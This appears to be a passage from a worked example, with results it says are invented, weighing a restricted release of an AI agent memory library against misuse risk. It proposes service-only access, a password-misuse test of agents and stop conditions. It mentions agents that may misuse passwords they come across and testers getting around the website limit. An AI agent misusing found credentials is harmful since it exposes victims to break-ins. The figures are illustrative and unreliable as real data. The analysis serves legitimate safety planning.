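In the worked example, whose results are all invented, the library leads to 80 extra break-ins and makes stronger AI arrive between 15 minutes and a day sooner. Nobody yet knows whether the library makes agents more likely to misuse a password they come across.

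The team isn't alone in its optimism, since real free tools like this one already exist. OpenHands, for instance, can hand web tasks to a browsing agent, according to *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Agent Frameworks on Code-centric Software Engineering Tasks* (2025). The library's memory is more original and is the part AI developers would want to copy.

The team should not release the library as free software. It can go ahead with a narrower version on these terms:

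1. The library runs as a service on the team's computers, for customers whose identity the team has checked.
2. It opens only the office websites that a customer has registered.
3. The team publishes its overall test results but keeps the rule for choosing notes private, except from safety testers.
4. Before launch, the team repeats the password test with 1,500 runs on each side.
5. One engineer spends a year on safety work that nobody else would have done, such as a free tool that checks agents' saved notes for signs of misbehaviour.

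These terms should prevent most of the extra break-ins, because a newcomer to crime can no longer download the library or point it at a victim's website. They also make it harder for AI researchers to use the library or copy its method.

The year of safety work is meant to make up for the lost time. On the earlier assumptions of 1,000 people in the safety field and C = 10, one person-year makes up for about 53 minutes. That offsets the low estimate of a quarter of an hour even if the engineer is only a third as productive as the average person in the field. It doesn't offset the high estimate of a full day, but the team deliberately set that estimate too high, and the restrictions should reduce the actual loss. If the team can't spare the engineer, it shouldn't launch, because saving paperwork doesn't justify the risk on its own.

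The plan has drawbacks. Customers would have to trust the team with their data, outsiders couldn't inspect the code, and people who can't afford the service would get nothing. The team would also have to run a business instead of giving away a library.

Any of these findings should stop the launch:

- In the longer test, agents with the library misuse the password clearly more often than agents without it.
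- Shared memory lets a thousand agents do AI research together much faster, so that the library helps a large AI company far more than it helps one user.
- The expected rival turns out not to exist, and nobody else is likely to supply similar memory for years.
- Professional testers can get around the limit on websites, and the library then makes them much more successful at breaking in.

Other findings would justify releasing the library freely. If a rival publishes equally good memory software, keeping the team's version private protects almost nobody. The team should also reconsider if trials show that free access would help hospitals and power companies repair their systems enough to make up for the break-ins and the lost time.
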